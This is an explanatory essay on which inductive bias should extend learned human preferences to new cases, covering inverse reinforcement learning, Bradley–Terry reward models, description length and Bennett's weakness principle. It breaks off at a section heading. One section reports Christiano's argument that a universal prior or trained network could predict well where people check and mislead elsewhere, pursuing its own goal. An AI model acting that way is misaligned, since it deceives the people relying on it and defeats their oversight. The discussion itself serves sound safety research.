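# Which inductive bias should extend learned human preferences to unseen situations

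## How preferences are inferred from limited data, and what the data leave open

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from what they do, choose or approve. Developers use it because few people can write a rule that captures what they want in every case, while most can demonstrate good behaviour or pick the better of two answers. This evidence is a small sample of a person's choices. A household assistant that has observed its owner for a year will still encounter requests, offers and accidents unlike any in that year, and many accounts of what she wants will fit her observed behaviour equally well.

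The account the assistant acts on then depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities.

### Rewards, policies, planners and regret

The field takes most of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent's world consists of states. In each state it takes an action, and the action leads, perhaps with some chance involved, to another state. A reward function scores states or actions, and it serves as a formal stand-in for what a person wants. A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each state. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return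 adds up the rewards over time:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A person's behaviour doesn't directly reveal what she wants. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have been letting a child win. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accounts for this with a planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, an observer sees the behaviour p(R), but not p or R separately.

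Regret measures how much a mistake about R costs. It is the value lost, by the true reward function, through following a given policy instead of the best one:

regret = (value of the best policy under R) − (value of the policy actually followed under R)

Suppose that, from this morning onwards, the best policy would give the owner a reward of 10 and the assistant's policy gives her 4. The regret is the difference, 6. Regret is calculated with the true reward function, so an assistant that is wrong about what its owner wants can have a large regret while estimating that it has none.

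Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for estimating a reward function instead of copying what the owner does: the assistant may have to outperform the owner, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. The need to work in new environments matters most here, because a copied policy does not cover states the owner was never in, whereas a reward function, if it is the right one, still assigns them scores.

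### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual problem by starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward it optimises. They first described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, a reward function meets this condition if, in every state, the person's action leads to expected future reward at least as high as any other action would.

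Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. The one that is zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. It is the simplest example of a degenerate solution, a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly but gives no usable information about what the person wants. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. This rules out the zero reward, but it is also an inductive bias, since nothing in the observed behaviour favours the sharper reward over the others. Later work has used other biases. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, narrows the candidates with priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards.

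Any IRL method must also assume something about the planner. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. A common softer assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected value). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and her choices approach the optimum as β grows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, such as framing effects and loss aversion, which random noise does not describe. Assuming nothing about the planner is worse, however, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour.

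### Learning from comparisons

In the second main method, people compare outputs. A typical record contains a prompt, the response a person preferred and the response they rejected. A reward model is a network trained on such records to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models to steer training.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give, each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and

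P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If two replies have scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that people choose the first reply with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chose the first reply, the penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chose the second, the penalty is about 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other.

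The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. Comparisons can therefore show that one reply is better than another, but not whether either is good in itself.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference records as judgements made under instructions and time pressure rather than ground truth. An annotator may reward length because it looks helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Preferences can also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles and disagreement between annotators among the ways people violate the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the model does not hold, training converges on the Bradley–Terry scores that come closest to the real choice probabilities, and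 more data do not remove the remaining error.

Both methods assume that a single number can represent a person's wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values for which they may have no common scale. The doubt is serious, but abandoning reward functions would not solve the problem of unseen cases, which arises for any account that must answer questions people have not yet answered.

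### What the data leave open

Even unlimited data may not single out the right reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what such data leave undetermined for several kinds of demonstration and comparison.

Some of the ambiguity left by the data is harmless. A reward function can be changed by adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it, suitably discounted, on leaving. Along any path the bonuses and deductions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the choice of policy does not change. An assistant that learns either the original or the changed reward will serve its owner equally well, provided it stays in the environment where it learnt.

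Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of what can happen in the training environment constrain the reward for steps that cannot occur there. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if an assistant moves to a setting with very different reachable states, what it learnt "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm".

Much smaller changes can be enough. Suppose an owner keeps ordering a fruit box that holds apples half the time and pears the other half, and her behaviour fits an average value of 5 per box. She may value apples at 10 and pears at 0, or the reverse, or both at 5, and her orders would be the same in all three cases. If the shop runs out of apples, a box will hold only pears and be worth 0, 10 or 5 to her, and no number of past orders would be enough to tell which. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement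 Learning*, proved a general version of this for the standard models of behaviour. If actions have different effects in even one state of the new environment, rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. The data therefore cannot guarantee that a learner will guess right after a small change. This does not mean it will usually guess wrong, but a right guess depends on something besides the data.

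Comparison data show the same dependence at a practical scale. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity, which is low when two score functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still differ on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four on comparisons from one of them, UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following tasks.

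| Training data | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |

The two datasets at the bottom concentrate on safety, and their comparisons provide little information about the tasks in the test. The order is not perfect, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to larger gaps between the scores a model learns from it. The test labels also came from another reward model, not from people. Still, every row used the same amount of training data, so quantity cannot explain the differences. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the underlying limit as one where comparisons carry information only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. For example, a dataset that compares poems only with poems and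 recipes only with recipes does not show how any poem ranks against any recipe.

### Why some bias is unavoidable

A no-free-lunch theorem generalizes these cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose there are n possible cases, each with one of k possible labels, and the learner knows the labels of m cases. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules agree with everything it has seen. For any unseen case, those rules divide equally among the k labels. A learner that gives every rule the same initial probability therefore assigns each label probability 1/k in an unseen case, however many other cases it has observed.

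Their illustration uses a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and most people guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three observations just as well and turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers, so the preference for 0 comes from the person answering rather than from the observations.

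Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject the conclusion some writers have drawn from such theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six, which leaves four possible ways of labelling the last two. Any prediction is right about both bowls in one of the four, about one bowl in two of them, and about neither in the last, so its average error is one half. They point out that this average treats all four possibilities as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Nobody has to make that assumption. Their criticism still allows the narrower conclusion that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions has an inductive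 bias.

A developer cannot avoid choosing a bias by learning it from data, such as the records of thousands of earlier owners. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when each owner is treated as a single case whose label is her complete set of preferences. The owners already studied then place no logical constraint on the next one. Their records are useful only to a learner that already has a bias, though a reasonable one, toward treating people as similar in particular respects.

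Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend that designers state the bias explicitly, as an input to the learner alongside the data, and judge the learner relative to that bias. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue for a single bias, towards simplicity, in every domain of interest. On either view, the choice of bias needs a defence other than fit to the sample, because every candidate fits.

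### Two features and four rules

Such choices can be compared case by case in a small example. An assistant must judge actions by two features: whether its owner benefits and whether she has agreed. It has seen her approve of actions with both features, such as moving a meeting at her request, which freed her afternoon, and disapprove of actions with neither, such as buying a subscription she did not ask for and never reads.

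The assistant has never seen the mixed cases. An action could benefit her without her agreement, such as switching her to a cheaper electricity tariff without asking, or she could agree to something that doesn't benefit her, such as an extended warranty that duplicates cover she already has. Two verdicts are known out of the four kinds of action, and each of the other two could go either way, so 2⁴⁻² = 4 rules fit.

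| Kind of action | Owner's verdict so far | "benefits" | "agreed" | "both" | "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and agreement | approved | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Benefit without agreement | none | approve | disapprove | disapprove | approve |
| Agreement without benefit | none | disapprove | approve | disapprove | approve |
| Neither | disapproved | disapprove | disapprove | disapprove | disapprove |

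Comparing the two familiar kinds of action would not help identify the owner's rule. Suppose the owner prefers an action with both features to an action with neither 95 per cent of the time, and the assistant scores actions by adding a weight for benefit to a weight for agreement. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the two weights must sum to about 3. A weight of 3 for benefit and 0 for agreement gives the rule "benefits", and the reverse gives "agreed". Weights of 1.5 each put actions with only one feature halfway between the approved and disapproved kinds. The rule is then "either" or "both", depending on where the assistant sets the threshold for approval, which the comparisons do not determine. More comparisons of the same sort would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between the two weights.

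Real assistants face far more than four kinds of action. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 1,048,576 kinds, and if an assistant knew its owner's verdict on a thousand of them, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 rules would still fit those verdicts.

Three general recommendations compete to make the choice:

- Simplicity: choose the account with the shortest description length, that is, the one that the shortest statement or program can express in a given language.
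- Weakness: choose the account with the largest extension, that is, the one that allows the most cases or completions while still fitting the data.
- Maximum entropy: among the probability distributions that satisfy the known constraints, choose the one that is most spread out.

Any of these biases will sometimes pick the wrong account, so comparing them requires knowing both how often each is right and how much its errors harm the owner. The owner may mind much more if the assistant wrongly switches the tariff than if it wrongly holds back, or the reverse. From here on, saying that a bias "fails safely" means that the owner suffers little harm when the account it chose is wrong.

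## The case for the shortest account of what people want

Occam's razor is the principle that when several hypotheses explain the same evidence, the simplest is preferable. Gallistel (2016), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, finds it in scientific thinking as early as Pythagoras. An assistant that follows it would act on the shortest account of its owner's wishes that fits what the assistant has observed. Anyone defending this approach has to explain how to measure an account's length, and why a short account should be right about actions the owner has never judged.

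### Measuring length

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints them and stops. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p, then

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : p prints x }

A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because very few such records can be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. The same measure applies to rules. "Approve whatever she has agreed to" has a short program, while a list of a thousand unrelated verdicts has a long one. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. No program can compute this length in general (Bennett, 2025, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*), so practical methods approximate it.

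The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff defined in 1964, gives each program p a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit therefore halves the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. Suppose 1 stands for an owner's approval and 0 for her refusal, and the record so far is 0101. To predict her next verdict, we compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total for 01011.

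Practical work more often uses minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed from the late 1970s. Its two-part form chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data using the hypothesis. The second number is based on Claude Shannon's result that the most efficient code uses short words for probable data and long ones for improbable data. A verdict takes 0.15 bits to state if H gave it a probability of 0.9, but 3.32 bits if H gave it a probability of only 0.1.

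Suppose an owner accepts every offer that benefits her, except before nine in the morning, when she refuses everything. All the offers benefit her, and one in ten comes before nine. A short account, "she accepts whatever benefits her", takes 10 bits to state and gives acceptance a probability of 0.9. A longer account that includes the exception takes 30 bits and gives each of her decisions a probability of 0.99. The totals are as follows.

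| Verdicts recorded | Short account | Account with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 + 18.8 = 28.8 bits | 30 + 0.6 = 30.6 bits |
| 80 | 10 + 37.5 = 47.5 bits | 30 + 1.2 = 31.2 bits |

The short account wins until the record contains about 44 verdicts. After that the exception saves more bits than it costs.

Without a penalty for complexity, flexible hypotheses would be chosen too often. Gallistel drew 100 samples of ten numbers from an exponential distribution and fitted other distributions to them. The Weibull, which is more flexible, fitted better than the exponential that generated the numbers in every sample, and the normal distribution did so in 98 of them.

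### Why a short account is less likely to fit by chance

Washington State University's *Why prefer short hypotheses?*, a page of teaching notes, gives the standard argument that a short hypothesis that fits is unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are fewer short hypotheses than long ones. Suppose twenty of an owner's verdicts are as unpredictable as coin flips. Any particular rule then has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all twenty. There are 2,046 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, so the expected number of lucky matches among them is about 0.002. There are more than two billion descriptions of thirty bits or fewer, and about 2,000 of those would match by luck. A ten-bit rule that fits has therefore probably captured something real about the owner, while a thirty-bit rule that fits may well be a coincidence.

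The counter-argument in the same notes is that any small set of hypotheses has this advantage, including the set of decision trees that have a prime number of nodes and use only features beginning with Z. The arithmetic is a reason to choose a small set of rules before looking at the data, but shortness is only one way to define such a set. Preferring shortness requires believing that the language has short expressions for the things people care about.

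The argument also covers only new cases of the same kinds as the old ones. In the two-feature example, all four rules fit the owner's judgments no matter how many familiar actions the owner judges, so a long record of successes would not help to choose among them.

Solomonoff's prior comes with a guarantee that does extend to new kinds of case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) states that if some program of length ℓ bits correctly describes the behaviour, the prior's mixture of programs gives the observed sequence at least 2 to the power of −ℓ times the probability that this program gives it. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who had the right program from the start by at most ℓ bits, however long the sequence. Suppose the true account of an owner's wishes takes 1,000 bits and determines every verdict. Predicting a verdict with probability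 one half adds one bit of loss, so the learner could be in complete doubt about at most 1,000 verdicts.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for simplicity. It favours accounts that are short in absolute terms, because the limit on total error is lower for shorter accounts. But the guarantee assumes that the learner finds out each verdict after predicting it. It also doesn't limit where the errors fall, so an assistant could predict the verdicts on a year of routine requests almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the first unusual one.

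### Simple rewards and simple goals

Ng and Russell applied the bias to reward functions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Besides preferring rewards that separate the observed policy sharply from its rivals, they penalised large rewards. In outline, their method maximises

separation − λ × (sum of the absolute values of the rewards),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this form of penalty encourages a reward function that is zero in all but a few states, and that raising λ makes the estimate simpler.

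An owner who walks to the kettle every morning may value only the tea, or she may value every step of her usual route and the tea most of all. The penalty favours the first account. If someone moves the kettle, an assistant with that account will go to the new place, while one with the second will be drawn towards the old route. Here the sparse reward generalises in the way most people would expect. With λ set too high, however, the penalty outweighs any separation, and the best reward function is zero everywhere. That is the degenerate solution again, so a learner can't use simplicity without some measure of fit to balance it. (Armstrong and Mindermann found that degenerate solutions remain among the simplest when the learner must infer the planner as well.)

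Attributing a goal to someone can shorten a description of their behavior. Orseau and colleagues compare two ways to describe a system: as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because its policy network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

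In their theory, device descriptions and reward functions can both be weighted by 2 to the minus their length. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of explanation and updates them by Bayes' rule. The experiments were simpler. A triangle moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons, and the only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, each weighted equally. A device was a lookup table that gave a response to each combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The table below shows the negative log likelihood of the movements under each kind of explanation, so lower figures mean better predictions.

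| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route, the difference of about 6.9 means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of a goal. A goal also explained the slow route better, even though that route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When the agent model allowed only a single fixed goal, it scored 92.1 against 64.5 for the device. Lower scores are better, so the triangle's movement was wrongly judged to have no purpose. When the agent model allowed for changes of goal, its score fell to 30.3.

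The results support the idea that goals summarise behaviour compactly, if the learner's hypotheses include the kind of goal that drives the behaviour. The experiments gave all four goals equal weight, so they don't show that the shortest goal is the right one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that the method had been tried only in small gridworlds.

### Learning rules from demonstrations

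Some wishes are easier to express as a rule than as a sum of rewards. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) inferred a reward function from an agent's journeys across a grid to tiles where it could recharge. On that grid, the reward function led to the right behaviour, which was to recharge and stay out of the lava. But when they removed one recharging tile, the route with the highest total reward ran through the lava. The rule "never enter lava, and recharge at some point" forbids that route, whatever its total reward.

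Program induction searches for rules of this kind by treating them as small programs. A grammar generates the candidates, and each choice in the grammar has a probability. Every additional word multiplies a rule's prior by a number below one, so long rules start out improbable without a separate penalty. Noah Goodman and colleagues used this approach in 2008 to model how people learn categories from examples. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar approach to tasks such as setting a table. Its prior comes from probabilistic programming, and the inferred rules were over 90 per cent similar to the true ones.

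*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives a full example of the shortest-account approach. An agent moves on an eight-by-eight grid, where wind pushes it downwards one time in 32. It has to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. If it gets wet, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges. The learner has to work out this task from one or two journeys.

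Each candidate rule is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the colours of the tiles along a journey, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the journey at the end. The score is a version of two-part MDL, with lower scores better:

score = size of the automaton + θ × surprise of the demonstrations

Size is the length of the automaton's encoding. Surprise is −ln P, where P is the probability that an agent trying to satisfy the rule would have made the demonstrated journeys. This agent favours actions that lead to success and is otherwise as random as possible. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, had already found a way to do such calculations in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of a journey.

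The search repeats these steps:

1. List up to twenty of the smallest automata that agree with every journey labelled so far, and draw one, with smaller automata more likely. At the start there are no labels.
2. Work out how an agent following this rule would behave, and look for points where the demonstrations depart from that behaviour. If the rule is only "avoid lava and recharge", the wet agent's detour to the drying tile is surprising, since it could have gone straight to a recharging tile.
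3. Pick a journey that leaves the demonstration at such a point, and reverse its label. In this case the direct route changes from a success to a failure, which makes the detour look sensible.
4. Add the label and draw a new automaton. Keep it if its score is better, and occasionally even if it is worse, so that the search does not get stuck. Every ten rounds, go back to one of the better candidates so far.

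In one experiment the learner received only two complete journeys. In another it received a single unfinished journey, along with the knowledge that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. In both cases it learned that a wet agent must dry off before recharging, and in the second it found a probable rule in fewer than six rounds. A search that went through automata in order of size did clearly worse, although it examined more of them. Both methods used the same score, so the comparison measures the speed of the search, not the merits of short rules.

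The researchers gave the learner two further biases by removing blank tiles from the labelled journeys and merging repeated colours, which steered the search away from rules that count steps. They also point out that a learner can't discover a duty to avoid lava from a grid that contains none. A clause about lava would lengthen the rule without making any demonstration less surprising, so the best-scoring rule always leaves it out.

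The task could also be solved without a preference for short rules. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treated all 930 rules from a small grammar as equally likely beforehand. Among the rules that every demonstration satisfied, they preferred the one that random movement would satisfy least often. If random movement satisfies one rule half the time and another one time in a hundred, they score 0.7 and 4.6 per demonstration, so the second is preferred. From five demonstrations, their program found the exact rule about drying off in about 95 seconds. The grammar allowed only fairly short rules, but the program chose among them by how narrow they were.

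### One concern or two

In the two-feature example, simplicity favours "benefits" and "agreed", which each mention one feature, over "both" and "either", which need two features and a connecting word. Suppose the assistant's language has twenty features, and half the prior is divided equally among the twenty rules that name one feature and the other half equally among the 380 rules that join two features by "and" or "or". A one-feature rule then has a prior of 1/40, or a description length of 5.3 bits, and a two-feature rule has a prior of 1/760, or 9.6 bits.

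Each shorter rule therefore starts with 19 times the weight of each longer one. If the choice is among the four rules in the example, "benefits" and "agreed" have a probability of 47.5 per cent each, and "both" and "either" have 2.5 per cent each. The probability that the owner would approve of the unrequested tariff switch is 50 per cent, since "benefits" and "either" allow it, and the probability for the useless warranty is the same. Yet the assistant is 95 per cent sure that she would approve of exactly one of them.

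Preferring the shortest rule all but commits the assistant to the view that only one feature matters to the owner, without determining which one. This is a substantive view about her, and her verdicts so far provide no evidence for it. Many people would want an assistant to check both that an action helps them and that they have agreed to it. An assistant that has to act on one shortest rule must also break the tie, and either choice leads it to approve one of the mixed cases.

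A single new verdict doesn't remove the problem. If the owner objects to the tariff switch, only "agreed" and "both" remain, with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of "agreed", so the assistant is 95 per cent confident that she wants the warranty. If she then refuses the warranty, only "both" remains. A little evidence can therefore overcome the bias, but it has to come from the mixed cases.

### The complexity of human values

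A common objection to simplicity is that human values are complicated. People care about health, privacy, humour, fairness and keeping promises, and how to balance them in particular situations. The shortest account of what people want might leave out most of this.

Complicated behaviour can have a simple source, as AlphaGo's play does. Similarly, a short principle such as "do what the person would approve of if she understood the effects" can cover an enormous number of cases. But the assistant can only apply this principle if it can work out what she would approve of, which requires much of the detail the principle leaves out.

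A more general reply is that MDL favors a longer account when the evidence supports it. Gallistel explains that the number of bits needed to encode a model grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the number needed to encode the data grows in proportion to their amount. With enough data, a more complex model that captures real structure will therefore give a shorter total encoding. The owner's rule about mornings became worth stating after about 44 verdicts, and subtler preferences would become worth stating after more. Until then, a learner that uses the whole Solomonoff prior keeps the longer accounts at a lower weight.

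This answers the objection for preferences that come up often, but less well for those that matter greatly and seldom come up. Suppose the owner could not bear to lose her late mother's letters. A clause about them takes 20 bits to state and saves about 3.3 bits each time it explains a decision. If the subject comes up twice in a year, the clause saves less than 7 bits, so the shortest account omits it. Under MDL, a preference's weight depends on how much it helps compress the record, and therefore on how often it appears there, not on how much the owner cares. The objection is therefore strongest in unfamiliar situations, where the assistant may have to act on a preference that barely appears in its records.

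### Christiano on universal priors

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a stranger objection, that the Solomonoff prior may be unsafe to rely on even with unlimited computing power. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets the argument out in detail. The prior gives more weight to shorter programs, however long they take to run. A program that simulates a whole universe from simple laws can be shorter than one that describes a particular person directly, and so get more weight. Some simulated universes may contain intelligent beings. If those beings realised that someone elsewhere was using the prior, they could make their program's output match that person's observations, so that the program kept its weight. When an important decision depended on the next prediction, they could change the output to suit their own aims. A learner using this prior could therefore predict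 its owner's wishes correctly for years and then mislead her on an important decision.

The argument depends on such universes having short descriptions. As a guide, the essay uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It estimates that a universe with purposeful beings might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. The observations leading up to an important decision might contain a million bytes of information, and any program that predicts them must be correspondingly long. Including a universe would then add little to the program's length.

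According to the essay, a program that predicts well and later misleads need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because the change doesn't have to be written into it. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the beings inside that universe work out their strategy themselves.

In the discussion under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic raises a different objection, that the beings can't discover which part of their world the program prints. In the critic's example, 80 output instructions each have three equally likely settings, so there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and even very intelligent beings could only guess. Christiano answers that the beings could ignore the settings nobody can influence and act on many of the others at once. He adds that an honest program has a similar problem, because it needs many bits to locate the data from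 one particular camera in a simulated world.

The exchange doesn't settle the matter, and the figures on both sides are rough guesses. Nobody can run the Solomonoff prior, so the argument supports no predictions about existing assistants, but it weakens the case for treating the prior as an ideal that practical learners should approach as closely as they can. The speed prior, which Orseau and colleagues discuss as a computable alternative, counts a program's running time as well as its length. This would reduce the weight of programs that simulate universes, but it would also reduce the weight of any correct account of a person's wishes that takes a long time to apply.

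In a 2020 essay that *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines, Christiano brought the argument closer to practice by pointing out that fitting a neural network to data also involves a prior, which nobody chose because they believed it. If a better prior exists, training may produce a network that has in effect learned it and uses it to pursue a goal of its own. Such a network could give good answers where people can check them and bad ones elsewhere. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem would be in practice, and it depends partly on which explanations trained networks favour. His remedy is to start from a prior that people would endorse on reflection. *Notes on Learning the Prior* strongly criticises this proposal but does not abandon it. Under the proposal, an assistant would choose the account of what people want that people find most plausible, rather than the shortest one. People's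 judgements of plausibility would then need to be reliable in situations they have not yet faced.

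## The case for the least restrictive account

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least, regardless of its length. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he names this principle Bennett's Razor and states it as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary."

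How much a hypothesis rules out depends on what it means, not on how long it is when someone writes it down. Bennett's example of a short statement that rules out a great deal is "all things are blue crabs", which is false of nearly everything. A long statement can rule out nothing. Bennett argues for the razor on the grounds that nobody knows which possibilities will come about, and a less specific hypothesis contradicts fewer of them.

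Suppose an owner has approved of a grocery order on each of the last ten Mondays. "She wants groceries on Mondays" and "she wants groceries" both fit, and the razor favours the second because it also allows an order on a Thursday. The principle is meant for learners with little information. Bennett's article for general readers in The Conversation, *Can machines be self-aware?*, equates intelligence with needing less information to make accurate predictions.

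### Definitions

Bennett's theory starts from states, which are complete ways the world could be. A "program" is anything that is true in some states and false in others, so it works like a possible fact. A vocabulary is a finite set of these facts, namely the ones a particular learner can tell apart. The other terms build on it:

- A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together.
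- A completion of a statement is any statement that contains all of its facts, with or without others.
- The extension of a statement is the set of its completions.
- The weakness of a statement is the number of completions in its extension.

Suppose a vocabulary contains three facts about a purchase, which can occur in any combination: it is cheap, it is for the kitchen, and it arrives today. The statement "cheap" has four completions (cheap alone, cheap and for the kitchen, cheap and arriving today, and all three), so its weakness is 4. "Cheap and for the kitchen" has a weakness of 2. The empty statement, which asserts nothing, has a weakness of 8.

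A task consists of inputs and correct outputs. An input is an incomplete description, and an output is one of its completions. In Bennett's chess example, an input is a position, an output is a sequence of moves from that position, and the correct outputs are the sequences in which a particular player wins.

A policy, in this theory, is a statement that limits how the learner may complete inputs. Let E_I be the set of all outputs available for the task's inputs, E_π the extension of the policy, and O the set of correct outputs. The policy is correct when

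E_I ∩ E_π = O,

where ∩ means the overlap of two sets. A correct policy therefore allows every correct output and no incorrect one.

Learning goes from a child task to a parent task, which has all of the child's inputs and correct outputs plus further inputs. For example, an assistant's year of observing its owner is a child task, and everything she may ever need is a parent task. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) applies the same scheme to living things, with an organism's survival so far as the child task. Several policies are usually correct for the child task. Bennett's learner picks the weakest one, and has generalised if that policy is also correct for the parent task.

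### A case where the shortest and weakest policies differ

In the purchase example, every added fact makes a statement both longer and stronger, so the shortest statement is also the weakest. When some combinations of facts are impossible, the shortest statement may not be the weakest. Bennett gives an example with eleven facts, labelled a to h, j, k and z, which can occur in only six full combinations. The inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}.

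| Full combination | Available for the known inputs? | Correct? | Allowed by {z}? | Allowed by {j, k}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b d e g j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b c d e k | yes | no | no | no |
| a c d f j | no | unknown | no | no |
| a c f h j k | no | unknown | no | yes |
| e f g h j k | no | unknown | no | yes |

Both {z} and {j, k} allow the two correct outputs and exclude the incorrect one, so both are correct policies. Bennett measures length by the number of facts, so {z} is shorter. But {j, k} is weaker, because it allows four of the combinations and {z} allows only two. The last two rows belong to situations the learner has never met. A learner that minimises length picks {z}, which rules those rows out, while one that maximises weakness picks {j, k}, which allows them.

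The published example is flawed because {j} alone is also correct. It allows both correct outputs and excludes the incorrect one, which doesn't contain j. It is as short as {z} and, because it allows five combinations, weaker than {j, k}, so the weakest correct policy is also among the shortest. Adding {b, c, d, e, j} as a seventh possible combination and an incorrect output repairs the example, because {j} is then no longer correct. This makes {z} the only correct policy with a single fact and {j, k} the weakest correct policy, so Bennett is right that the shortest correct policy need not be the weakest.

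### The proof that weakness maximises generalisation

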